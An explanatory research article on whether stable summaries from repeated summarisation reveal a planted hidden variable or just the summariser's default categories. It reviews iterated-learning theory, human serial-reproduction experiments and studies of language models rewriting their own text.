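# Testing stable summaries on synthetic documents with planted hidden variables

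## What is being tested, and why plant the answer in advance?

Repeated summarisation means summarising a text, then summarising the summary, and so on until another round changes only the wording. The final text is a stable summary. It can look like a finding about the documents because everything dispensable has been removed, but it may equally reflect the habits of the summariser, whether a person or a language model (a program trained to continue text, like those behind chatbots).

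One way to find out which is to generate documents from a known hidden variable, meaning a quantity that shapes the documents without appearing in them as a label. An experimenter chooses the variable and sets its value for each document, then a generator, usually a language model, writes documents to match. These documents form a synthetic corpus, and the variable is called a planted variable. The experimenter runs the summariser until the summary is stable and checks whether it contains the planted variable. No published experiment seems to run this whole procedure, so the evidence comes from work on its parts.

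### When a summary stops changing

For a single document, let V₀ be the original text and R the summariser. Each round produces Vₜ₊₁ = R(Vₜ), and an exact fixed point is a text for which Vₜ₊₁ = Vₜ. A model may keep moving commas and hyphens in a text that has otherwise settled, so Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, added a looser standard. They counted the single-character edits between one version and the next and divided by the length of the longer version. They treated a text as settled when this figure stayed below 0.02 and the word count changed by less than 3 per cent for two rounds in a row. Their model was revising conference abstracts and had been told to keep every claim, which is a less drastic task than summarising. All 50 abstracts in their main set settled within ten rounds.

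The looser standard is not enough on its own for summaries. It allows up to 19 characters to change in a 1,000-character summary, and turning "parks" into "taxes" takes only three. So a test of stability has to compare content as well as characters.

Some chains never settle on a single text. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) documents repeated paraphrasing that ends in a loop, with the same few versions recurring at a fixed interval. That interval is often two, according to the overview in *Mutation Without Variation* (2026). The paraphrasing researchers expect loops in any task where the earlier text can be reconstructed from the later one. Summarising doesn't fit that description at first, because it discards material. But once a summary has reached its final length, another round is similar to paraphrasing, so a loop becomes possible.

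In a closed chain, the summariser condenses each document in the corpus, then condenses the pooled summaries until one text remains, and then keeps summarising that text. After the first round it reads only its own output, so a detail that drops out can come back only if the summariser adds it unprompted. In a chain with fresh documents, the summariser can still read the originals in later rounds. *Multi-LLM Text Summarization* (2024) describes such a scheme, in which each model gets both the source text and the previous round's summaries from the second round on. *Chain of Summaries* (2025) has a variant for single documents that improves a first summary by testing it against hard questions.

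### Four hundred letters to a city council

Suppose a city council has 400 letters from residents, 100 each about parks, noise, taxes and schools. Half the writers have lost their bus route, 50 on each topic. No letter mentions this, but it affects what people complain about. When these writers discuss parks, they tend to complain about how far away the nearest playground is, while other parks letters are about litter and broken benches. Their letters about schools focus on the early start, their letters about taxes on the cost of a second car, and their letters about noise on the traffic outside.

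The letters fall into eight groups of 50, one for each combination of topic and whether the writer lost the bus. Exactly half the writers on each topic lost the bus, so a summary that lists the four topics gives no information about the bus.

The test runs a summariser until its summary of the letters stops changing, then checks whether that summary mentions the topics, the lost bus route, or both. A list of the four topics would be true and could well be stable, but it would be weak evidence of anything, because a summariser that sorts every pile of letters by topic would have produced it whatever else the letters had in common.

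### Why a stable summary looks like evidence

The answer bears on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed over several years. Informally, the hypothesis is that many different minds in the same environment come to use the same concepts. Much of the discussion takes place on the forum LessWrong, whose topic page *Natural Abstraction* includes a reason in its definition: for most systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than the system itself.

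Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's work, illustrate the hypothesis with a mouse fleeing a cat. The mouse doesn't need to know how each hair on the cat moves, because noise washes out those effects before they reach it. It does need to know the cat's position and direction, and so would an animal with quite different goals. The hypothesis requires only that different minds draw on a limited and fairly discrete stock of concepts, not that every mind holds all of them. Someone who has never seen snow lacks the concept, but picks it up from very few examples.

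Wentworth's favourite example is a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their motion, until the only useful facts left are the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. This is true for any observer, human or not. Under the general principle, which Wentworth calls the Telephone Theorem in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, information that travels any significant distance must be approximately conserved along the way. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) turns this idea into a formal condition on hidden variables.

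Repeated summarisation seems to work the same way. One writer's complaint about a broken bench disappears in the first round, while a grievance that colours 200 letters has 200 chances to be kept. If several quite different summarisers end up with the same text after ten rounds, one might conclude that the concepts in it come from the letters rather than from the summarisers.

### The rival reading

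The comparison with a gas is imperfect because what survives a chain of summaries depends on the summariser, which has the same biases at every step, rather than on physics. A summary can therefore be perfectly stable without revealing anything about the letters. If a summariser copies its input, every text is a fixed point. If it writes "Residents raise a range of concerns" whatever it reads, that sentence is the only fixed point for every corpus.

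Real summarisers lie somewhere between these two cases, and the rival reading is that they lie close enough to the second to matter. On this reading, the stable summary shows the summariser's default categories, the groupings such as topic or sentiment that it tends to use whatever the documents contain. Two studies offer some support. Wu and colleagues describe the region where their abstracts settled as "model-preferred", though they had no known structure in the abstracts to compare it with. Earlier, in *SummIt* (2023), ChatGPT revised its own summaries over several rounds while human annotators checked the edits. The researchers found that the model could keep refining by its own criteria for a good summary instead of people's, which they called over-correction.

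Agreement between summarisers is weaker evidence for the optimistic reading than it may seem. *An Ontology of Representations* (2026) argues that present AI systems in general converge on the human-scale world as filtered by human instruments and theories, rather than on the world itself. If that is right, five models that learned from much the same human writing could all report parks, noise, taxes and schools because their training was alike, and an outside observer could not tell this from five independent discoveries.

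People's concepts also vary with their work. Traditional Polynesian navigators follow a voyage by imagining a third island and tracking its position against the stars, and Western anthropologists had considerable trouble understanding what the navigators were describing. A clerk who forwards letters to departments needs to know their topics, while a transport planner might notice the buses by the tenth letter. The hypothesis allows for this, since different minds may use different parts of the common stock of concepts. But that makes it hard to refute with a single summary, because a summariser that leaves out the bus might have had no use for the concept rather than been unable to form it.

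### What the answer key adds

With real letters, the two readings are very hard to tell apart. Suppose the council's stable summary lists only four topics. The letters may contain nothing else, or the summary may have missed 200 people who lost their bus. Rereading the letters may not help, because the person rereading them has default categories too. A summary that does mention transport isn't much more reliable, since a model might produce complaints about transport for any city. The council could interview all 400 writers, but it would have to know what to ask.

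An experimenter who plants the lost bus route has a list of the 200 writers before the first letter is written, so they can tell when a summary omits the route. They can also detect a lucky guess if the same summariser reads a null corpus, built the same way but with no planted variable. If the summary of the null corpus also mentions buses, those mentions came from the summariser or from the generator's habits.

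Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, shows the benefit of this in an experiment about something other than summaries. Jerpelea had a language model write ordinary-looking text while nudging it, at each word or piece of a word, towards one of eight unrelated features of its internal activity. A second, smaller model learned from the resulting corpus. A simple readout of that model's internal activity then identified the active feature 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing evenly among the eight and 76.2 per cent for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process. Only someone who built the corpus can calculate the ideal observer's score, so found text would provide no such ceiling for comparison.

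The control was just as useful. A model trained on text written without nudging also beat chance on the nudged documents, because the eight features occur in normal writing. Without the control, Jerpelea could have overestimated the effect of the planting. The lost bus route has the same problem, since some people who still have their bus also complain about long walks.

### The complaint about missing tests

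In March 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner found it worrying that the natural abstractions programme still had no major empirical test. Nearly two years had passed since Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis, and over three since work on natural abstractions began. Testing was the original reason for developing the theory, and Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mostly an empirical claim.

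In one small earlier check, in April 2021, Wentworth simulated a randomly wired network and calculated what information one region of 110 nodes gives about a distant region. That information had between three and ten dimensions, depending on how one counts, so a compact summary existed. But people have no everyday concepts for the parts of a random network, so the result could not show whether such summaries match human concepts.

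Wentworth replied in the comments under the review. He liked the experiments it proposed, and said he had run similar simple checks the summer before on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. He wrote that he was trying to reach the right answers quickly, not to provide "some impressive defensible proof", so he ran experiments only in so far as they told him something. He added that the details he had yet to work out made it hard to know whether an experiment measured the right thing. This is a decent reason for a researcher to put off a demanding test, but it gives everyone else little reason to believe the hypothesis in the meantime. A planted variable would also reduce part of this difficulty, because it fixes in advance what the experiment is supposed to find.

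Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell then tried something more ambitious. Wentworth's *The Plan − 2024 Update* describes the three to four months they spent, around the start of 2024, on an image editor that would let users change natural latents inside an image-generating network. They hoped the edits would feel like changes to things people recognise. The editor did not work very well and, worse, they learned little about why. Wentworth calls the project a "pretty major mistake". He thought it worked about as well as the handwritten-digit checks, but the standard was much higher because the editor had to move one person's head, whereas before it had been enough to move anything in a natural way. Several weeks on fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable.

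By the end of 2025 the work was still mainly theoretical. Wentworth describes an empirical route, training networks of different designs on data from the physical world and checking whether their representations converge, but he considers it much less well understood than the theory. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an undated entry in a survey of alignment research, puts the whole field at one to ten full-time researchers.

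Wentworth deliberately avoids text because he wants raw data close to the physical world, and he considers strings of symbols to be high-level representations far removed from it. Commenters on his 2024 update objected that text is cleaner than pixels and maps more naturally onto concepts people understand. They may be right about choosing what to study inside a network, but Wentworth's point limits what a test of summaries can show when it uses text. A letter already reflects its writer's concepts. Recovering the lost bus route would therefore show that the summariser had found what 200 writers shared, but it would be much weaker evidence about whether minds unlike ours would use the same concepts to describe the city.

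## Why might a stable summary describe the summariser and not the documents?

Research on how languages change gives a mathematical basis for suspecting that a stable summary only shows the summariser's default categories. People learn a language from others who also had to learn it. Researchers model this as iterated learning, in which a learner hears some sentences, guesses which language produced them, and produces new sentences for the next learner. A closed chain of summaries has much the same form, since each summary is the data for the next round.

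Griffiths and Kalish (2007) showed in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* that, in the simplest case, such a chain leads to the learners' prior (what they expected before seeing any data), even if every learner reasons correctly from the evidence. In the long run, the text at the start of the chain makes no difference.

### How a chain of careful learners ends at its prior

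Let h stand for a hypothesis and d for data. In the original setting, h is a language and d a set of sentences. For a summariser, h could be a scheme for organising a pile of documents and d the text it reads. The prior p(h) is the probability the learner gives each hypothesis in advance. The likelihood p(d|h) is the probability of seeing those data if the hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, which is the probability of the hypothesis once the learner has seen the data:

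p(h|d) = p(d|h) p(h) / p(d)

Here p(d) is the probability of the data averaged over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. It is the same for every hypothesis, so the posterior is proportional to p(d|h)p(h).

In each round, the learner picks a hypothesis with probability equal to its posterior probability. It then generates new data from p(d|h) for that hypothesis, and the next learner sees only those data.

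To see why this process settles at the prior, suppose that at some round the chance of each hypothesis already equals its prior. The data that the learner produces then occur with probability p(d). The next learner picks from p(h|d), and averaging over all the possible data gives

Σ p(h|d) p(d) = Σ p(d|h) p(h) = p(h)

where both sums run over d. The last step works because the probabilities p(d|h) add up to one. So the next learner's hypotheses follow the prior too, as do those of everyone after.

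That makes the prior a resting point, but it doesn't show that the chain gets there. The chain also has to be ergodic, meaning that it can get from any hypothesis to any other and isn't limited to returning to a hypothesis at fixed intervals. An ergodic chain has a single resting point and approaches it from every start. Griffiths and Kalish recognised the procedure as a Gibbs sampler, a standard statistical method that samples two linked quantities by holding each one fixed in turn and redrawing the other. Here the joint distribution is p(d|h)p(h), and the distribution of hypotheses alone is the prior. Known results about Gibbs samplers imply that the chain's distance from the prior shrinks geometrically.

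Intuitively, the chain uses the first text only once, as a single piece of evidence, whereas the prior affects every round.

The result holds only if all the learners have the same prior and likelihood, and the likelihood correctly describes how the previous learner produced the data. The learners must also sample from the posterior instead of picking its most probable hypothesis. The amount of data they pass on affects only the speed of convergence.

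Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" broadly, to include everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, such as experience in other areas or a limited working memory. They suggest thinking of the prior as the amount of evidence a learner needs before adopting the hypothesis. A language model's prior would therefore include both its training and the wording of its instructions.

### Two schemes

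Suppose a summariser can organise some documents either by a planted scheme, such as the lost bus route in the council's letters, or by its default scheme, such as topic. Its prior is 0.1 for the planted scheme and 0.9 for the default. Each scheme produces its own typical kind of document with probability 0.8 and the other scheme's typical kind with probability 0.2.

Start the chain at the planted scheme. With probability 0.8 the summariser writes a document typical of that scheme. When it reads this document in the next round, the posterior for the planted scheme is

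(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 30.8 per cent

so the default scheme is still ahead, although the evidence points the other way. If the summariser happened to write a document typical of the default scheme, the posterior for the planted scheme is only 2.7 per cent. Overall, the chance that the chain still holds the planted scheme after one round is 0.8 × 30.8 + 0.2 × 2.7, or 25.2 per cent. It falls to 12.6 per cent after two rounds and 10.4 per cent after three, and it tends to 10 per cent, the prior. After n rounds it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.168ⁿ.

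A chain that starts at the default scheme approaches the same figure from below and is at 8.3 per cent after one round. By the third round the two chains differ by less than half a percentage point, so an observer who sees only the result can hardly tell which scheme the chain started with.

Passing on better data, or more of it, delays this but doesn't change the final result. The table gives the chance that a chain that started with the planted scheme still has it.

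| What each round passes on | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document, typical with probability 0.8 | 25.2% | 12.6% | 10.4% | 10.0% | 10% |
| Five such documents | 74.8% | 56.7% | 43.6% | 13.4% | 10% |
| One document, typical with probability 0.99 | 90.8% | 82.5% | 75.0% | 40.4% | 10% |

A summary that states the planted scheme in plain words is hard to misread, so it is probably closest to the case with probability 0.99. Such a statement has a fair chance of surviving ten rounds. An experimenter who stops at ten could therefore see the planted variable in the summary and call it stable, even though it would have disappeared by round 50.

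In all these chains, the probability of each scheme settles, but a single chain keeps switching between the schemes and spends about a tenth of its rounds on the planted one.

### Picking the best hypothesis instead of sampling

Sampling is a strange way to write a summary, because a person who thinks one reading is 70 per cent likely would normally write down that reading every time.

In the two-scheme example, always picking the more probable scheme makes things worse. Even a document typical of the planted scheme leaves that scheme with a probability of 30.8 per cent, so the summariser picks the default after one round and keeps picking it.

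With a weaker preference, such as a prior of 0.7 for the default scheme, a document typical of the planted scheme gives that scheme a posterior of 63 per cent, so the summariser picks whichever scheme each document is typical of. The chain then changes scheme with probability 0.2 in each round and spends half its time on each. The chain behaves the same way for any prior between 0.5 and 0.8, so the long-run result does not reveal how strong the preference was.

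Now suppose that half the documents fit both schemes equally well. If the summariser always picks the default for these, the chain is in the default scheme 85.7 per cent of the time. A slight preference can become dominant in this way, because a prior of 0.6 for the default leads to the same figure, whereas a sampler with that prior would have ended at 60 per cent.

Griffiths and Kalish show that, in general, this kind of chain ends up roughly centred on the hypotheses with the highest prior, with a spread that depends on noise and on how much the hypotheses overlap. The prior still affects the result, but one can't infer it directly from the result as one can with sampling.

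### Going back to the documents

A closed chain loses the planted scheme because it uses the documents only once. Suppose instead that the summariser reads five original documents, all typical of the planted scheme. Each document multiplies the odds in favour of that scheme by four, so one reading of all five moves the odds from 9 to 1 against to about 114 to 1 in favour, a probability of 99.1 per cent.

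If the summariser rereads the same five documents in every round, along with its own previous output, the chain stays at that level. Even a chain that starts at the default scheme reaches 97.2 per cent after one round and 99.1 per cent after two. The convergence result still holds, but the chain now converges to the posterior after reading the five documents instead of the prior. In this case, repetition is neither better nor worse than a single careful reading.

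However, when the planted scheme is true, all five documents point the same way only about a third of the time. If four documents support the planted scheme and one counts against it, its probability is 87.7 per cent. With three for and two against, that drops to 30.8 per cent. A summariser with strong defaults needs a reasonable number of documents and has to read them properly.

Perfors and Navarro studied the more general case in which each learner sees new events in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world* (2011). They were puzzled by the claim that the world has no effect on the languages people end up with, since one would expect words to follow any natural groups of things in the world.

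They traced the claim to Griffiths and Kalish's assumption that a language is a rule for what to say about each event. Such a rule includes no information about which events are likely, so a learner can't learn anything about the language just by observing events. In symbols, P(h|x) = P(h), where h is the language and x is the set of events the learner observes.

Perfors and Navarro drop this assumption, and their result holds under two conditions:

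- P(h|x) differs from P(h), so observing events makes some languages more probable than others before the learner hears a word about them.
- The events each learner sees are a representative sample from Q(x), the true distribution of events. More precisely, P(h|x) for the sample a learner actually sees is close to the average of P(h|x′) over all the samples x′ that Q could produce.

If the learners sample from their posteriors and the chain is ergodic, the chain's distribution over hypotheses h settles at approximately Σ P(h|x)Q(x), summed over observations x. This is the average posterior of someone who observes the world directly. It still depends on the prior, and it equals the prior if the learners observe nothing.

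In the two-scheme example, with five new documents from the planted scheme in every round, this formula gives the planted scheme 74.8 per cent, while an exact calculation gives 77.1 per cent. The approximation is therefore quite good even with samples too small to be very representative.

To meet the condition on P(h|x), a summariser must have access to the documents, and its schemes must make some documents more likely than others. Four topic headings can accommodate almost any pile of letters, so a summariser that only decides which heading each letter belongs under may reread all the letters every round and learn nothing about whether the headings suit them.

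Perfors and Navarro also tested their result on people, using 36 squares in six sizes and six shades from black to white. In one condition the sizes fell into a small group and a large group. In another the shades fell into a dark group and a light group, and in a control condition both varied evenly. Each condition had two chains of 20 people. The first person in each chain learned a random three-letter word for each of 18 squares and then had to name all 36. Each later person learned from the previous person's answers.

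The number of words fell sharply, and the remaining words came to match the groups. The adjusted Rand index measures how closely two ways of sorting the same items agree. It is 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they agree no better than chance. Where the sizes fell into groups, the final words scored 0.704 against a division by size and 0.079 against a division by colour. Where the shades fell into groups, they scored 0.065 for size and 0.696 for colour. In the control condition, both scores were close to zero.

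The experiment ran only two chains per condition, and the researchers call the results somewhat preliminary. They also leave a harder test for later, in which a chain would start with words that sort the squares by size when the squares fall into groups by colour. The groups in the squares can easily reshape a random vocabulary, but a summariser's default scheme may be much harder to change. The title of the journal version, *Language evolution can be shaped by the structure of the world* (Perfors and Navarro, 2014), is slightly more cautious, with "can be" in place of "is".

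### When the experimenter plants the prior

Psychologists noticed the drift towards expectations long before anyone described it mathematically. In 1932 Frederic Bartlett showed someone an Egyptian hieroglyph that looks like an owl, asked them to draw it from memory, showed that drawing to the next person, and continued until the owl had become a cat. He thought people were replacing unfamiliar details with familiar ones. But he didn't know exactly what his participants expected, so he couldn't check how closely the result matched their expectations.

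Xu and Griffiths (2010), in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*, solved this by giving people a known prior. Participants learned to use width to tell fish on an imaginary fish farm from ocean fish. The farm fish averaged 3.66 cm wide for one group and 4.72 cm for the other, with a standard deviation of 1.3 cm in both. Each participant trained until they reached 80 per cent of the best possible score.

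Each participant then saw a fish for half a second and adjusted another fish to match it from memory. The first person in each group saw 120 widths spread evenly from 2.63 to 5.75 cm. Each later person saw the widths the previous person had produced. Each group had 18 people, so it produced 120 chains of 18 rounds.

The two sets of chains began with identical fish, and the first participants' answers averaged 4.22 cm in one set and 4.21 cm in the other. By the 18th participant, the averages had moved apart in the direction of the training, to 3.20 cm in the group that had trained on narrower fish and 3.68 cm in the other.

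People's memory of the fish looked fairly accurate in any single round, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.86 between the width they saw and the width they produced. Similarly, a reader who compares each version of a summary with the one before may find little wrong each time.

But the planted prior did not fully determine the result. The trained averages were 1.06 cm apart, while the final ones were 0.48 cm apart. Both final averages were also well below the trained ones. In a second experiment, each person unknowingly reproduced their own earlier answers in three chains of 40 rounds. The averages over the second half of the chains were 3.32 and 4.01 cm, again below the trained averages.

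Xu and Griffiths suspected that participants' existing ideas about the width of fish had influenced their answers. When they repeated the task without any training, they found a general bias that helped to explain the low averages. The results after eighteen rounds therefore reflected both what the experimenters taught and what the participants already believed. A language model's default categories are likely to be a similar mixture, since an instruction to organise letters by neighbourhood, for example, is added to the model's existing tendencies.

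In their mathematical model, a chain can also stop changing completely. When people remember a width, they tend to give an answer between the width they saw and the average they expect. If memory and reproduction added no randomness, and each answer were 80 per cent as far from the expected average as the one before, only 11 per cent of the original distance would remain after ten rounds. The chain would eventually settle at the expected average, and this stable answer would contain no information about the fish at the start. Xu and Griffiths set this version aside because people's answers always vary, but it may better describe a language model with little randomness in its output.

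Widths are much simpler than texts, but the prediction has also held for at least one task that is more complicated. Kalish (2007) reports an experiment in which chains of people learned mathematical functions from one another and ended up with functions that reflected their own biases.

### From people to GPT-4

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied the method to GPT-4. They treated convergence to the prior as useful because it could be used to measure expectations that are hard to get by asking the model directly.

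In one task they told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked what age he would live to. If the answer was 80, a program drew a new current age at random between 1 and 80, and GPT-4 made a new prediction from that age. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task. They set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to 1 to match the assumption that learners sample.

Most chains settled quickly. Settling took an estimated two rounds for lifespans, three for cake baking times and 11 for film earnings. The resulting distributions looked broadly like those from earlier experiments with people, though the comparison was mostly by eye because the human data were available only as published graphs. GPT-4 did better than people on the reigns of Pharaohs, which people tend to overestimate.

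A prior can be accurate, as the Pharaohs show, so a summary that drifts towards the model's prior may still be true, like the list of four topics in the council example.

The results for coin flips were stranger. Zhu and Griffiths told GPT-4 how many of ten flips had come up heads and asked it to predict the number in 100 more. A program then simulated ten new flips with that chance of heads, which GPT-4 used for its next prediction. The predictions moved close to no heads or all heads. Chains of people had given similar results, but it is odd to conclude that anyone expects coins to be totally biased.

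Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offered another explanation. Suppose a model has no expectations about coins and scales up what it sees, so that three heads in ten becomes 30 in 100. The ten simulated flips vary by chance, and the next prediction follows them. Eventually all ten come up the same, and from then on the prediction never changes. If the chains start with three heads in ten, 30 per cent of them end at all heads and 70 per cent at all tails. The procedure therefore makes the model appear to believe that coins are totally biased, which Cui and Yu call a "false prior".

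They proposed checking this by starting the chains from different values. Where the chains end up should depend on the starting value if the model is scaling up, but not if it is sampling from a posterior.

The experiment covered six models, all at temperature 1. With coins, GPT-4o mini behaved almost exactly like the model that scales up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B each gave the same distribution from every start, and none favoured the extremes. The two Claude models' distributions centred on even odds. With lifespans, all six models reached similar distributions whatever the start.

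So whether a chain reveals a prior can depend on both the model and the question. The evidence covers only two tasks on old models, and the rates may differ in current systems. But the coin example is enough to show that a chain can settle without reaching either the truth or the model's expectations. A chance choice of words in the second round might make a summary keep one subject and lose another, and later rounds would have only that text to work from.

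The check can also mislead when several different starting texts lead to the same summary, because that summary could still be an artefact of a small habit in how the model answers. GPT-4o ended at all heads from every start, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads, so chains could get stuck only at all heads. Cui and Yu do not take this as a belief that coins always land on heads.

### Where summarising differs from the model

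Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their method relies on the language model behaving like an approximate Bayesian reasoner. Their procedure helps it do so, because a program generates the data for each new round using a known rule. In a chain of summaries, however, the model both reads and writes, and nobody knows whether it interprets its own summaries in a way that matches how it writes them.

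A summariser also has to shorten a text, whereas the Bayesian learner produces new examples of what it believes. The summariser may well recognise the planted variable but leave it out because there is no room, or because the instructions ask for main topics. The two schemes in the example also don't have to compete in real summaries. "Residents wrote about four topics, and half of them had lost their bus" covers both, and a generous word limit would leave room for both.

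Exact fixed points cause a more basic problem. The convergence result applies to chains that can always move from one hypothesis to another, but a chain can't leave a summary that never changes again. Griffiths and Kalish call such states sinks. If there is only one sink, every chain that can reach it may end there, whatever the documents contain. If there are several, the starting text affects which one the chain reaches, so the final summary may well retain information about the documents. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a summary which has stopped changing describes only the summariser. This situation is common, since text that a language model repeatedly rewrites often stops changing or enters a loop.

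Using several summarisers breaks the assumption of a shared prior, but it does not necessarily cancel out their individual biases, because a summariser with a stronger preference has more influence. Suppose one summariser gives the planted scheme a prior of 0.1, another gives it 0.5, and a coin toss decides which takes each round. The average prior is 30 per cent, but the chain ends at 27.4 per cent. This difference is small, and it grows as one summariser's preference becomes more extreme. *When extremists win*, by Navarro and Perfors, studies mixed chains of this kind.

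A summariser may also have no concept of the planted variable, which amounts to a prior of zero. A zero prior stays zero whatever the likelihood, so no number of fresh documents will help. The variable will then be missing from the first summary, and comparing the first summary with the last would show that repetition did not remove it.

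## What do language models settle on when they rewrite their own text?

Researchers have had language models rewrite their own output for three to 500 rounds. Many of the texts eventually stop changing or enter a short loop, but this depends heavily on the instruction and on how randomly the model chooses words. Models told to preserve the meaning mostly kept to the original subject, while models given looser instructions could lose it altogether. None of the experiments planted a hidden variable, so they show what kinds of text models settle on, but not whether a stable text would contain such a variable.

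### ChatGPT summarises stories

The experiment closest to repeated summarising is an early one, reported in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (2023). Acerbi and Stubbersfield gave ChatGPT stories and other texts that psychologists had already tried on people. They asked for a shorter version, gave that version back with the same request, and stopped after three rounds. They ran five separate chains for each text, and coders checked which pieces of information remained after each round.

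The psychologists had designed the material to contain competing kinds of information. In one story, a girl flying to Australia sits near a man with a nasty cold (negative) and gets a seat in business class (positive). ChatGPT kept more of the negative items, by an estimated 12 percentage points. It also favoured details that fit gender stereotypes by 6 points, social information by 32 points and warnings about dangerous products by 52 points. People had shown the same preferences in the original experiments. The flight story also includes a man who takes an old woman's bag, perhaps to help her, and ChatGPT mostly resolved such ambiguous details as negative.

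So a summariser's preferences can affect both which details survive and what they come to mean. Repetition contributed little to this, because the biases were already present in the first summary. Repetition mattered more in chains of people, who early on kept more of the details that broke gender stereotypes, although their chains as a whole favoured details that fitted the stereotypes.

Three rounds are too few to show what a stable summary would contain, and the model dates from January 2023. The researchers knew the type of each item in advance, which gave the experiment something like an answer key. However, the items were written out in the texts, so ChatGPT only had to keep them, whereas a summariser has to infer a hidden variable.

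### Measuring the pull of an attractor

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 rounds and developed a way to measure what the texts were moving toward. They started from 20 human-written texts: ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments. They tested six models with three separate instructions, which were to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it. They ran each combination of model, instruction and text five times, and used software to score every version for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

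An attractor, in this setting, is a value that chains approach from many different starting values. To find it, the researchers took the 100 chains for each model and instruction and fitted a straight line relating a property's value after 50 rounds to its value in the original text:

final value = I + s × initial value

If the slope s is close to 1, differences between the original texts stay almost the same, while if it is close to 0, the initial value barely affects the final one. The researchers then assumed that another 50 rounds would follow the same line, with the old final value as the new initial value. The attractor's position is the value that the line leaves unchanged, I / (1 − s). Each block of 50 rounds multiplies a text's distance from this position by s, so they defined the attractor's strength as 1 − s.

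Suppose the line for length has I = 300 characters and s = 0.4. The attractor is then at 300 / 0.6 = 500 characters and has a strength of 0.6. A text of 1,000 characters would shrink to 700 after 50 rounds, 580 after 100 and 532 after 150. A text of 200 characters would grow to 380 after 50 rounds and 452 after 100. The gap between the two texts would shrink from 800 characters to 320 in the first 50 rounds.

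The fitted lines implied an attractor for every property, model and instruction. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and its scores quickly fell to around zero. The pull was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. The attractor's position also varied between models. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral 8x7B lengthened them.

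Results from a single round could be misleading. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's at first, but after nine rounds Llama's was much less toxic than Mistral's.

The finding that every case has an attractor is weaker than it sounds, because the method reports one whenever the slope is between −1 and 1. A slope slightly below 1 can result from a noisy measure. If a few gloomy words gave an article an unusually low positivity score, almost any rewording would bring the score closer to the average. The method also assumes a single attractor, but the positivity scores for both Llama models ended in two separate groups. A straight line could put the attractor between them, where few texts end. The researchers did check that the first ten rounds predicted the results at round 50, though they judged the match by eye.

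These four properties reveal very little about a text's content, which is a bigger limitation for a test of summaries. An insulting message about a war and a polite one about gardening can both end with a toxicity of zero and still be about different subjects.

In one example, the original text was an angry message to someone who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. After 50 rounds of rephrasing by GPT-3.5, it was shorter and calmer, but the writer was still ending the friendship over a false accusation and the comments about Vietnam. After 50 rounds of taking inspiration, it was a general piece about authentic relationships. After 50 rounds of continuing, it was a tribute to a dead friend. A reader could not work out the original dispute from either of the last two texts.

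### Loops in repeated paraphrasing

A language model that repeatedly paraphrases its own text can end up alternating between two sets of similar wordings. In the main experiment of *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, eight models paraphrased English sentences for 15 rounds. Each model's score was 1 minus the average share of characters that differed between a version and the one two rounds earlier. GPT-4o scored 0.81, and Llama 3 70B, which had a weaker cycle, scored 0.60. A perfect loop between two versions would score 1, but so would a text that had stopped changing, so the score alone doesn't prove that there is a loop. Comparing all the versions with one another gave better evidence, because the odd-numbered versions resembled each other and so did the even-numbered ones.

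The loops were hard to break. They persisted when the prompt switched randomly between four options, when four models took turns and when the temperature was raised to 1.5. Asking for varied vocabulary and sentence structure lowered GPT-4o mini's score on paragraphs from 0.80 to 0.67. Replacing 5 per cent of the text with synonyms after each round had little effect, but swapping words around lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.62. When the new version had to differ from both of the previous two, the loop became three rounds long.

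The researchers also used Llama 3 8B to measure how predictable the other models' paraphrases were, and found that they became more predictable over the rounds. They concluded that different models tend towards similar wording, which is another reason to be cautious when several summarisers agree.

Still, repeated rewriting did not turn different sentences into the same one. For most models, similarity to the original fell in the first round and then changed little, and the models with the strongest loops tended to preserve the most meaning. After seven rounds, a paragraph in praise of Australia still mentioned unions, immigrants, beaches and the idea of a "fair go". But the writer had called Australia the best country in the world, and the later version concluded that it was "one of the most remarkable places on Earth". This much weaker claim would barely lower an overall similarity score.

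### Chance in the choice of words

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one, while sampling picks one at random according to the probabilities. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods over 50 rounds of rephrasing, using four models and 450 opening sentences from collections of book, film and news texts.

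Greedy chains usually reached a fixed sentence or a short loop within a few rounds. Starting from "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5 7B alternated between that sentence and "We start with a prologue". Llama 3.1 8B alternated between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue". Both loops kept the prologue from the original sentence, but the choice of verb came from the model. Llama also added the reference to a story, which isn't in the original.

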